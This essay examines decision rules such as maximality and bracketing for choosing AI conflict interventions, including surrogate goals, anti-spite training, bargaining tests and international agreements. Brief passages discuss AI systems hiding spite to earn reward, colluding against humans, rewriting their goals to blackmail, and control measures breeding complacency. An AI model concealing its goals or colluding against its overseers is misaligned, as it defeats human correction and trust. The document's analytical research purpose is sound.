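# Bracketing and unawareness-based decision rules for choosing AI conflict interventions

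## AI conflict work and the difficulty of judging its effects

Bracketing and unawareness-based decision rules are methods for choosing between actions when nobody can foresee most of their consequences. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed them for people who want to do good impartially, counting every affected being however distant, but who cannot find a defensible estimate of the distant effects. Such estimates are especially hard to make for work on AI conflict, meaning costly conflict, such as war, carried-out threats or failed bargaining, in which AI systems are parties or decide for the parties. A funder of research to prevent such conflict hopes to change how AI systems that do not exist yet will interact, in a future that may be very long, and the research might make matters worse.

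### How AI conflict could arise

Most disputes end without a fight, because fighting destroys some of what the parties want. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human capabilities), defines costly conflict as inefficient, meaning there was another outcome that every party would have preferred. Why intelligent parties would still fight is an old puzzle about war, and the standard answer is the bargaining model. The political scientist James Fearon set out this model in 1995, and Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

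Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. The winner of a war takes the whole pot, minus a share d that the war destroys. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. For example, if each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Any deal that gives A more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 is then better for both sides than fighting. The width of that range always equals d, so a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

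Private information can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose each side believes that its own chance of winning is 70%. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, so their demands add up to 1.12 and no division of the pot satisfies both. If each side is less overconfident and believes its chance is 60%, the demands add up to 0.96 and a deal remains possible. Honest disclosure would help, but each side has a reason to bluff about its strength. Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AI systems. Benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and engineers have little insight into how an AI system will pursue its goals.

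When the sides can't commit to future terms, there may be no workable deal that both prefer to war, even if both know everything. Suppose they bargain twice, over a pot of 1 each time, and A's chance of winning a war is 90% today but only 10% tomorrow. A war today settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of each pot, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to A. If A keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 today and 0.28 tomorrow, because B could then secure 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to A, so A attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 1.5 and B 0.5 over the two rounds, since war leaves B with an expected 0.16, but B cannot bind itself to honour such a deal once it has grown strong. AI systems that improve themselves, or whose abilities jump with more data and computing power, would produce power shifts of this kind.

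Goldstein writes about war between AI systems and humanity, but the same calculation applies to two AI systems that bargain on behalf of rival states or firms. Such systems may also have remedies that humans lack. Programs that can read one another's code can make commitments that depend on that code, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory of such programs to cases with private information. However, Clifton and colleagues point out that conflict which humans consider harmful might not be harmful by the AI systems' own values. Better bargaining would not help if a system's goals include making its rival suffer.

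### Why some people made it a priority

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, works to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes suffering on a cosmic scale. In December 2019 it began to publish a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The Center reasoned that threats by powerful AI systems, or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. Someone who wants to coerce an altruist has reason to threaten what the altruist most wants to prevent, and an AI system may be able to carry out threats on a scale that no human state could. The Center cited the Cold War as a precedent for the danger of strategic threats.

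A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* replied that the agenda made sense for people who prioritize preventing suffering far above preventing extinction, but that for others, different technical safety work would probably achieve more. This disagreement is about how much good the work does. The Center on Long-Term Risk later went further, calling making powerful systems more cooperative "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". That is true only if the sum of all the effects is positive, which is much harder to establish.

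A funder who takes the case seriously could face three options:

- The **research grant** pays for research on surrogate goals for future AI systems. A system with a surrogate goal would respond to threats as if it cared about something else, so that anyone who threatened it would aim at the substitute and leave its real goal alone.
- The **testing grant** pays for tests and training that make today's negotiating AI agents less prone to escalate.
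- **Doing nothing** means that the funder makes neither grant.

### Expected value and the far future

The ordinary way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest sum, its expected value. For example:

Option A has a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths, so it prevents 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 deaths in expectation. Option B is certain to prevent 60 deaths.

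A ranks higher even though it will probably achieve nothing, so uncertainty is not an obstacle in itself. The calculation requires a value and a probability for every outcome that matters.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people cannot judge acts by their consequences, because they would have to count all of them, and most lie in a future nobody can foresee. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the worry with a story passed on by a priest in Passau, in which a boy called Johann Kühberger pulled the young Adolf Hitler out of the Danube. Trivial acts have effects that reach just as far. In an example from *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016), helping an old lady across the road causes a delay of a few seconds that spreads to other people on the street. This changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, and so which people exist in every later generation.

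Greaves argues that an act's unforeseeable effects neither fade over time nor cancel out. They persist because each person who exists in place of another goes on to have effects of their own, and the number of such replacements grows over the generations. They don't cancel because the sum of many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, tends to move away from zero as the square root of their number. With 10,000 effects of size 1, the average distance from zero is about 80, which is far larger than a foreseeable benefit of 1. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that an act will in fact turn out better than its alternative.

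Greaves nevertheless thinks that cases like the old lady's, which she calls simple cluelessness, pose no problem for deciding what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator comes to power because nobody helped her. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel out, and the difference in expected value between helping and not helping depends only on the foreseeable benefit.

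Lenman had rejected this step because it rests on a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The general form of this rule contradicts itself. If someone draws a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the probability that it is red is 1/2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n when they are n separate colours. Greaves grants this but replies that some restricted version must be true, because people rely on one whenever they bet on an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, rejects her division between harmless and harmful cases and therefore treats cluelessness as a more serious problem.

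The harmful cases are those of complex cluelessness, in which a person has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh the two sets. Greaves's examples include going to war and raising taxes. The research grant is also a case of complex cluelessness, because surrogate goals might make threats harmless, but studying them might also help someone make threats more effectively. These two arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out, and we cannot call the odds even just because both are inconclusive.

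This leaves funders clueless in the sense that matters to them, because they cannot say whether one act is better than, worse than or exactly as good as another once all consequences are counted. Greaves left open how much this should trouble anyone. People choose degree courses and jobs under the same conditions without much distress, so the unease altruists feel may be excessive or may have some other source.

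### Unawareness

The effects of AI conflict work are hard to judge partly because of unawareness, which means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or having conceived of them only coarsely. Under ordinary uncertainty, the possibilities are known. Someone who rolls a die does not know which face will come up, but can list all six and say what each would be worth in a given bet. A government weighing physics grants in 1900 could not have considered nuclear deterrence, even as an unlikely outcome, because nobody had thought of it.

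Coarse awareness is less obvious. A funder may well have thought of the outcome "AI systems settle their disputes peacefully", but that phrase covers both a world in which they divide resources fairly among billions of contented people and a world in which they agree to exploit everyone else. To average over the worlds the phrase covers, the funder would need some idea of what they are and how likely each is, and the funder has none. Coarseness is harmless to someone betting on a die, who cares only about the upper face and not where the die stops, but it matters to someone who cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

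Unawareness is one source of complex cluelessness, but not the only one. A person could be aware of every possibility and still not know how to weigh the arguments about their probabilities. Someone can also admit to being unaware of some possibilities and still believe that a sound overall guess is possible.

### Ranges of probability and indeterminate comparisons

When the evidence doesn't single out one probability, one response is to use several. A person with imprecise credences has beliefs represented by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Greaves explores this model without insisting on it, and acknowledges the orthodox reply that a rational person settles on one distribution and acts on it.

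In a deliberately crude version of the research grant, the grant either helps (worth 100) or backfires (worth −100), and doing nothing is worth 0. The funder thinks any chance of success between 45% and 60% is defensible. The table gives the grant's expected values at three points in that range, along with those of a sweetened grant that has the same effects plus a sure benefit of 1.

| Chance that the research helps | Research grant | Sweetened research grant | Doing nothing |
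|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 21 | 0 |

The comparison between the research grant and doing nothing is indeterminate because some distributions in the set favour the grant and others favour doing nothing. Overlapping ranges don't make a comparison indeterminate if one act is better on every distribution. For example, the plain grant ranges from −10 to 20 and the sweetened grant from −9 to 21, but the sweetened grant is better on every distribution, so that comparison is determinate.

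Maximality permits an act unless some alternative is better on every distribution in the set. The distributions disagree about whether the research grant is better than doing nothing, so the funder may do either. Mogensen finds the rule attractive because it implies no preference where the distributions disagree. He also notes a drawback, which is that the rule can permit an act that is best on none of the distributions. If one grant is worth 10 on one distribution and −10 on another, and a second grant is worth the reverse, doing nothing is best on neither distribution but still permissible. He knows of no rival rule that is better overall.

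Both acts are permissible, but they are not equally good. If they were, they would have the same expected value on every distribution, and adding a sure benefit of 1 to the research grant would make it better than doing nothing. In the table, the sweetened grant is not better, because doing nothing still has the higher expected value at 45%. Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, which starved because it had no reason to prefer either of two equally good options. A sensible ass would pick one at random and feel no unease, whereas people who face complex cluelessness do feel uneasy. Greaves objects that maximality permits either option in both situations, and she sees more promise in a variant on which it is indeterminate whether each act is permissible.

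A person who accepts that no comparison between two acts is justified suspends judgment, and impartial concern for consequences gives them no reason to prefer either. They can still choose between the acts for other reasons, such as a promise to a grantee.

Mogensen applied these ideas to altruistic priorities. Very small changes in the chance of human extinction can dominate an expected value. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If the evidence cannot show whether a donation raises or lowers the chance of extinction, some reasonable probability distribution will count against the donation, however good its immediate effects, and maximality will permit the alternative. Mogensen argued this mainly about charities that help people now. He also objected that good evidence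 of efficacy is lacking for projects aimed at the long-term future, including efforts to spread awareness of the dangers of AI. He conceded that he could not prove that a rational person's probabilities must spread so widely, and relied on the strength of the intuition that they should.

### The order of the decision

To apply these ideas to the three options, a funder first lists the effects of each, including the ways it could backfire. The funder then represents beliefs about those effects with a single probability distribution or a set of them. Before reaching a verdict, the funder also accounts for unawareness, meaning possibilities missing from the list, because they could change the result. For example, an option may look safe because its expected advantage over doing nothing ranges from 3 to 20 based on the listed possibilities. But if the missing possibilities could plausibly subtract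 5, the range extends down to −2 and the comparison becomes indeterminate.

The funder then compares the options two at a time on every distribution. Suppose the testing grant has an expected value 2 higher than doing nothing on every distribution. Maximality would rule out doing nothing but still permit the research grant from the table, which beats the testing grant at 60% and loses to it at 45%. This assumption is optimistic, because the testing grant also changes which systems companies build and who gains from them. With all consequences counted, its expected value may range from negative to positive across the distributions, in which case maximality could permit all three options.

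Bracketing is a proposal for this last situation. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) start from the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. For the funder, that could mean ignoring the far-future effects of both grants and considering what remains, such as fewer harmful escalations among the agents people use today. Kollin and colleagues argue that the method favours work with near-term benefits over work on the distant future, which would count for the testing grant and against the research grant.

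## Listing the options and the ways each could help or backfire

Decision rules compare specific acts, so a funder who wants to reduce AI conflict has to say who would do what, at what cost, and what would happen otherwise. The research grant might be specified as paying two researchers for two years to work out how a developer could give an AI system a surrogate goal, and publishing the results. Without the grant, the researchers might work on something else, another funder might pay them, or AI developers might solve the problem later on their own. Funding the same work without publishing it is a separate option, because some published results could help people who want to make threats.

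### When work done now can change later conflict

Technical research can reduce later conflict only if AI systems would otherwise fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* gives two ways this could happen. Conflict might not be costly by the systems' own values, or the systems might be capable enough to start a costly conflict but not to avoid it.

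Advanced systems might avoid such conflicts by letting a rival inspect copies of themselves, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to honour a treaty. Clifton and colleagues doubt that these methods would always work. Early in the development of advanced AI, a system that takes time to make itself more transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another. Even much later, a system's willingness to fight may depend on facts so complex that a rival could learn them only through simulations that require a lot of computation.

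Better commitment tools can even lead AI systems to make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has built, both may commit before either finds out, and their demands will total 120%. A promise to back down if the demands clash may not help, because a rival that knows about the promise can safely demand more.

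Conflict research must also add something to ordinary alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their overseers want. It adds nothing if such alignment is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding conflicts that overseers would reject. Alignment might be insufficient because a well-intentioned system could make a bargaining commitment it cannot undo, or misunderstand its overseers' wishes after a catastrophe has left them unable to correct it. Alignment might be unnecessary if developers can make even a misaligned system less inclined to fight.

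Finally, the work's effects have to last into the systems that matter. Research on bargaining could last as a manual that overseers use to decide which commitments to discourage. Influence over a misaligned system is less likely to last. At some point in training, such a system may begin to behave well only because it understands that good behaviour earns reward, and further rewards may then do little to change its goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that coarse changes to training could still make a system less spiteful if they take effect before that point.

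Some of the research could also arguably wait until capable AI assistants could do it faster. If so, work done now is most useful where an early mistake would be hard to reverse. Meeting these conditions means only that the work can change something, possibly for the worse.

### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, distinguishes two kinds of robustness, a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä. Both concern a target variable, the quantity an act is meant to change. **Outcome robustness** means that changing the target in the intended direction would be good on balance. **Implementation robustness** means that the act would change the target as intended, without side effects that outweigh the gain.

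DiGiovanni's example is AI control, meaning measures that keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad, which targets the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Outcome robustness fails if nobody can tell whether it would be better for humans or misaligned AI systems to colonise space. Implementation robustness fails if the work makes AI companies complacent and so increases the risk of a takeover, or if it lowers that risk but makes a war between great powers sufficiently more likely. DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check for one kind of robustness and forget the other.

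The interventions below aim to reduce the damage from costly conflict involving AI systems. Suppose a project teaches AI systems to negotiate, and they fight less but also get better at conspiring against people. The project then fails on implementation robustness, because the harm is a side effect of how it reduced conflict. It fails on outcome robustness if the reduction in conflict itself causes harm, for instance because two dangerous systems stop wasting resources on each other.

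### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

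The numbers in the table are invented. The market is worth $300 to whoever gets it, the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business, and the agent gives in to either kind of threat 60% of the time. Burning money costs Alice $90, slightly less than the advertisements would cost her.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | +300 | −300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −100 | −500 |
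| The agent refuses and Alice burns money | −90 | 0 |
| Expected result of the ordinary threat | 140 | −380 |
| Expected result of the surrogate threat | 144 | −180 |

Alice's expected gain from the ordinary threat is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = 140, and the surrogate threat raises it to 144. If both threats cost her the same, she would be indifferent and might still choose the advertisements, so DiGiovanni favours making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper. Alice and Bob both do at least as well with the surrogate threat whether the chance that the agent gives in is 60% or any other figure, provided it is the same for both threats.

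This makes the surrogate goal a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) states the idea for parties that bargain through computer programs. Let p be the list of programs the parties would have used, and let u(p) be a given party's payoff from them. A change f that turns p into new programs f(p) is a safe Pareto improvement if u(f(p)) ≥ u(p) for every party and every p.

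Renegotiation is another example. Suppose system A demands a 50% say in the values of a future AI system, while system B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could switch to programs that make the same demands but add a fallback that applies only when the other program has one too. If bargaining fails, each proposes a struggle for control without doomsday devices, and they follow that plan if their proposals match. They could also simulate a war and honour the result.

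DiGiovanni considers such changes unusually robust because they don't require the parties to agree on a fair division, or any party to raise or lower its demands. He also expects advanced AI systems to use them without much encouragement, so the case for the research grant is that it would prevent early mistakes that close off the option.

A surrogate goal fails most simply when the agent does not take the surrogate threat seriously. If the agent gave in to money-burning only 20% of the time, Alice could expect 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 90 = −12 from the surrogate threat, and she would go back to the advertisements. Bob could respond by making his agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but if Alice doesn't understand surrogate goals, she may make the ordinary threat anyway. If the agent now gave in only 30% of the time, Bob's expected loss would rise from 380 to 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 500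 = 440. Through this failure of implementation, the surrogate goal would have increased the damage it was supposed to reduce.

Another failure of implementation is that a safety net can encourage risk-taking. Suppose an AI system would demand 50% of a resource if it knew that its rival had no fallback, but demands 60% because it expects the rival to have one. If the rival has none and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110% and a conflict follows that would not have happened otherwise. Some researchers therefore think that a system should make the same demands it would make if it knew that its rival had no fallback. DiGiovanni calls this foreknowledge independence and leaves open whether it is necessary.

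The research may also produce better tools for extortion. Suppose Alice can't bind herself to carry out her threat. Once the agent has refused, running the advertisements would cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so she won't run them and the agent can ignore her. A device that binds her makes the threat worth $140 to her, at an expected cost to Bob of $380. Some safe Pareto improvements depend on this same ability to make credible commitments. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI system might change its own goals to cooperate and make promises, but also to threaten and blackmail. Perfect commitment and disclosure might remove many causes of conflict, but implementation could fail here too. Clifton and colleagues warn that a partial improvement could embolden more actors to make threats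 and increase total losses.

Rules about surrogate goals could cause some harm. A developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and the system then could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed the humans. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans, which he thinks would add very little risk of misalignment. However, the exception would also let a system change its values if it wrongly concluded that it could not reach anyone. This is a side effect, so it also belongs under implementation.

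### An experiment with language-model agents

Researchers can already test whether an AI agent responds to surrogate threats as intended. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

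The agent could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. A method succeeded if the agent afterwards gave in to surrogate threats as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones. They compared four methods:

- A **simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples of the intended responses.
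- A **three-step procedure** first asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model never saw the surrogate threat when it made its decision.
- A **refined three-step procedure** used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

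Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was consistent across the language models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its three-step results were usable for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

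The researchers also looked for side effects. An agent that cares about burning money might waste effort campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the agents' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when it did not, which the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most circumstances. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus also scored much worse on some standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions.

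This is good evidence that a developer can install the behaviour in simple cases with few side effects. It is much weaker evidence of how real agents respond to threats, because the researchers had to adjust the models' starting behaviour before testing the methods. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers wrote instructions to correct both tendencies.

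The evidence about later systems is weaker still. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. The three-step result could carry over if later agents also run inside a program that detects and rewrites threats, because the procedure depends less on the model's goals than on how well it detects and rewrites threats. But the experiment included no real threatener who had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal, so it could not show whether threats would shift to the harmless target. It also left out disputes in which the victim can retaliate or a third party gets involved, where the equivalent surrogate threat may be unclear. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a more direct test.

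### Training against spite

A spiteful agent will accept a loss to harm another. Clifton and colleagues class spite, extreme unforgivingness and a taste for risk as conflict-prone preferences because they narrow the range of deals an agent prefers to fighting.

The bargaining model gives a sense of the size of this effect. In the earlier example, war was worth 0.4 to each side, so both preferred any split between 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose each side values an outcome at its own share minus half of its rival's. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to each. A peaceful share of x is worth x − 0.5(1 − x), which exceeds 0.2 only if x is above about 0.47. The range of acceptable deals shrinks to 0.47–0.53, a third of its former width. Spite also makes overconfidence more dangerous. Two sides that each put their own chance of winning at 60% could still find a deal without spite, but with this much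 spite each would need about 0.55 of the pot, so no split would satisfy both.

Training can produce spite by accident. Suppose an agent and its rival can each earn 10 points in a game, but the agent can give up 2 points to reduce its rival's score by 5, leaving the scores at 8 and 5. A developer who selects agents by their lead over rivals, rather than by their own scores alone, will favour this behaviour. Clifton and colleagues therefore propose finding and removing training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences. An agent might also pick up such preferences from human data, for example by copying a bias that people would reject on reflection.

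The proposal has an advantage over detailed lessons in bargaining because developers don't need to predict exactly what goals an AI system will end up with, only to know that a training environment rewards harm to others. But they have to make the change early. Implementation could fail if the system has already learned to behave well for the sake of reward, because it might then hide its spite, and developers who no longer see any would trust it with more.

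Removing an agent's willingness to punish could also backfire, because a reputation for vengefulness deters threats. Others may demand more from an agent that won't punish them. Clifton and colleagues want this kind of intervention to preserve agents' competitiveness, since otherwise an improvement by careful developers could give an advantage to agents from less careful ones. Developers could also overcorrect. Agents that learn to value one another's success might help each other against the people they work for, which would be a harmful side effect even if the agents never fought.

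### Tests of bargaining and escalation in deployed agents

The testing grant could reduce harm now, because developers can correct an agent that escalates a billing dispute into threats. It could also provide information about later systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects work on measuring and training cooperative behaviour in current language models to help research on both bargaining and the origins of conflict-prone preferences.

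DiGiovanni plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they reason correctly about safe Pareto improvements. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. He reports informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of explanation. He also expects clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well the results will transfer to future systems. The testing grant's value for the far future is therefore much less certain than its value for today's users.

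An agent that avoids escalation may do so by giving in. Suppose training raises the chance that Bob's agent gives in to Alice's ordinary threat from 60% to 90%. Alice then carries out the threat in 10% of cases, down from 40%, and Bob's expected loss per threat falls from 380 to 320. But Alice's expected gain per threat rises from 140 to 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 100 = 260. If this leads to 19% more threats, Bob is worse off overall, even though the number of carried-out threats falls by about 70%. Tests that count only escalations would record an improvement. This is a failure of implementation through a side effect, and a developer could guard against it by also measuring how much the agents concede.

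Training AI systems to cooperate can also help them collude, as a side effect. If two sellers' AI agents learn to avoid a ruinous price war, they also learn much of what they need to keep prices high. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that better cooperation between AI systems could also help them collude against humans. It left this danger out of its own analysis but thinks an overall assessment should include it.

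Like AI control, good test results could make companies complacent. A company whose agents had passed might let them handle disputes where a failure would do far more damage. Publishing a test also lets developers train their models on it, and the models might learn only how to pass. One of DiGiovanni's benchmarks measures whether AI systems can do research on safe Pareto improvements. He plans to keep it private because training on it might improve AI systems' general ability to reason about abstract problems, which could have harmful uses.

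### Agreements and incident channels

States and AI developers could also agree on limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. The risks they want to avoid include geopolitical instability and human extinction. Such an agreement acts on the people who build and deploy AI systems, so unlike training against spite, it does not need to change the goals of later systems. However, it works only while those people remain in control.

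An agreement could reduce conflict by limiting the shifts in power that Goldstein expects from AI. In the earlier two-round bargaining example, A attacked because war today was worth 1.44 to it and peace at most 1.28. Suppose an agreement slows B's growth so that A's chance of winning a war tomorrow is 50% instead of 10%. B could then get only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by fighting tomorrow, which leaves up to 0.6 for A. Peace is now worth up to 1.6 to A, so A no longer has that motive for attacking. Any agreement that keeps A's chance tomorrow above 30% has the same effect.

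An incident channel, a standing line of communication for AI accidents, addresses the problem of private information. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into another country's computers during a badly designed test. The second government has to guess whether this was an attack. The first government could use the channel to explain what happened, and could stop the agent before the second retaliates. Developers could use a similar channel when their agents damage one another's systems.

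These arrangements can also fail when implemented. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, and could use the channel to gain time. Better evidence would make lying harder, but the inspectors who gather it might learn about weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Clifton and colleagues discuss a possible remedy in which AI systems let copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what the parties need for a bargain. Limits that take effect at a future date could make a state rush to build the systems they would forbid. Once limits are in force, a suspected violation gives the parties a new dispute.

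### When less conflict might not be better

Most of the routes to harm so far concern implementation. All four interventions also share failures of outcome robustness, which are harder to list because they depend on what AI systems would do once at peace. Two misaligned systems that stop fighting might divide the world between them, whereas a long struggle might have left humans with some bargaining power. A peaceful settlement might also make one set of values permanent before anyone could improve them.

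The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing conflict between misaligned systems could reduce the chance of outcomes worse than extinction, even after humans have lost control for good. Someone who thinks carried-out threats would be the worst part of such a future will put more weight on this argument than someone who fears a stable and peaceful tyranny.

This problem is more serious for some target variables than for others. Surrogate goals are meant to change what happens when a threat is carried out, and replacing a threat to cause suffering with a threat to burn money seems good on almost any view of the future. An agreement that changes which states and companies build advanced AI affects much more than the number of conflicts, so its outcome robustness depends both on how they would use their power and on how badly a war would have gone.

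## Choosing between a single probability and a range

After listing the ways an option could help or backfire, the funder has to estimate how likely they are. In the crude version of the research grant, success is worth 100 and backfiring is worth −100, so each percentage point in the chance of success changes the expected value by 2. The funder should make the grant if that chance is 52%, which gives an expected value of 4, but keep the money if it is 49%, which gives −2. The funder can commit to a single probability or work with every probability that seems defensible.

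### The case for a range

Any single number would be arbitrary, because the funder has no record of similar grants and no theory that would favour 52%, say, over 49%. Kollin and colleagues find an early version of this objection in George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854). Boole accepted that an expectation grows stronger as favourable cases accumulate, but denied that its strength corresponds to a number.

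Some defenders of using a single probability reply that picking a number is merely uncomfortable. DiGiovanni, answering objections to his position in June 2026, says that difficulty is not his complaint. Nothing in the funder's evidence makes 52% a better answer than 49%, whereas a long division has a right answer even when it is difficult to work out.

The funder might try to get a single number by averaging over the range from 45% to 60%. With equal weight on every number in the range, the average is 52.5% and the grant is worth 5. If the weights are highest at 45% and fall steadily to zero at 60%, the average is 50% and the grant is worth nothing. Putting still more weight on the low end makes the expected value negative. The funder therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of weights, but is unlikely to find it in evidence that was too weak to justify a single probability. Kollin and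 colleagues think it borders on incoherence to demand precise weights while admitting that precise probabilities are arbitrary.

The other argument for a range is that the evidence fits many numbers. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that a person's set should include every probability distribution compatible with their evidence. Some evidence fits only a narrow range of numbers. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a biased coin that landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, with no pattern in the results. Anyone who knows this should put the chance of heads on the next toss very close to 83%. Research on surrogate goals has no such record, so many more numbers fit the evidence.

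Beliefs may also begin as comparisons rather than numbers. Suppose the funder is confident that the research has a better chance of helping than two fair coins have of both landing heads (25%), and a worse chance than there is of at least one landing heads (75%). The funder cannot say whether the research is more likely to help than a single coin is to land heads (50%). These judgments leave open every probability between 25% and 75%. Choosing a single number would commit the funder to an answer about the single coin that the funder has not reached. Richard Bradley, whose work Kollin and colleagues use, describes conditions under which a set of distributions can represent incomplete comparisons like these.

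Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that "compatible with the evidence" is hard to define. If it meant only that the evidence does not strictly exclude a number, then for an unprecedented project almost every number would qualify. The argument therefore supports using a range but does not determine how wide it should be.

### Mild sweetening

Even with a sure benefit of 1 added, the research grant was still not better than doing nothing on some distributions. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Kollin and colleagues give numbers for a case of Mogensen's, which can be used to work out how much sweetening settles a comparison. A donor chooses between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world depletes its resources and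 gain 50 if it does not.

The chance of depletion is 30% if the donor grants the wish. If the donor saves the child, population growth might raise that chance, and any figure from 30% to 80% is defensible. The table also includes a version of the malaria donation with a guaranteed extra benefit of 5.

| Chance of depletion after the malaria donation | Malaria donation | Malaria donation plus 5 | Wish donation |
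|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| 36% | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 80% | −60 | −55 | 6 |

A donor who was certain that 36% was the right figure would find the two donations equally good without the extra 5, so adding it would make the malaria donation better. It would not settle the comparison for a donor who uses the whole range, because the wish donation is still far better at 80%. The sure benefit would have to reach 66 before the malaria donation was at least as good on every distribution, whereas a sure loss of 9 would be enough to make it worse. How much sweetening counts as mild therefore depends on how far each end of the range is from the point where the options tie. For the research grant, which ranges from −10 to 20 compared with doing nothing, a sure benefit of 10 would settle the comparison in its favour.

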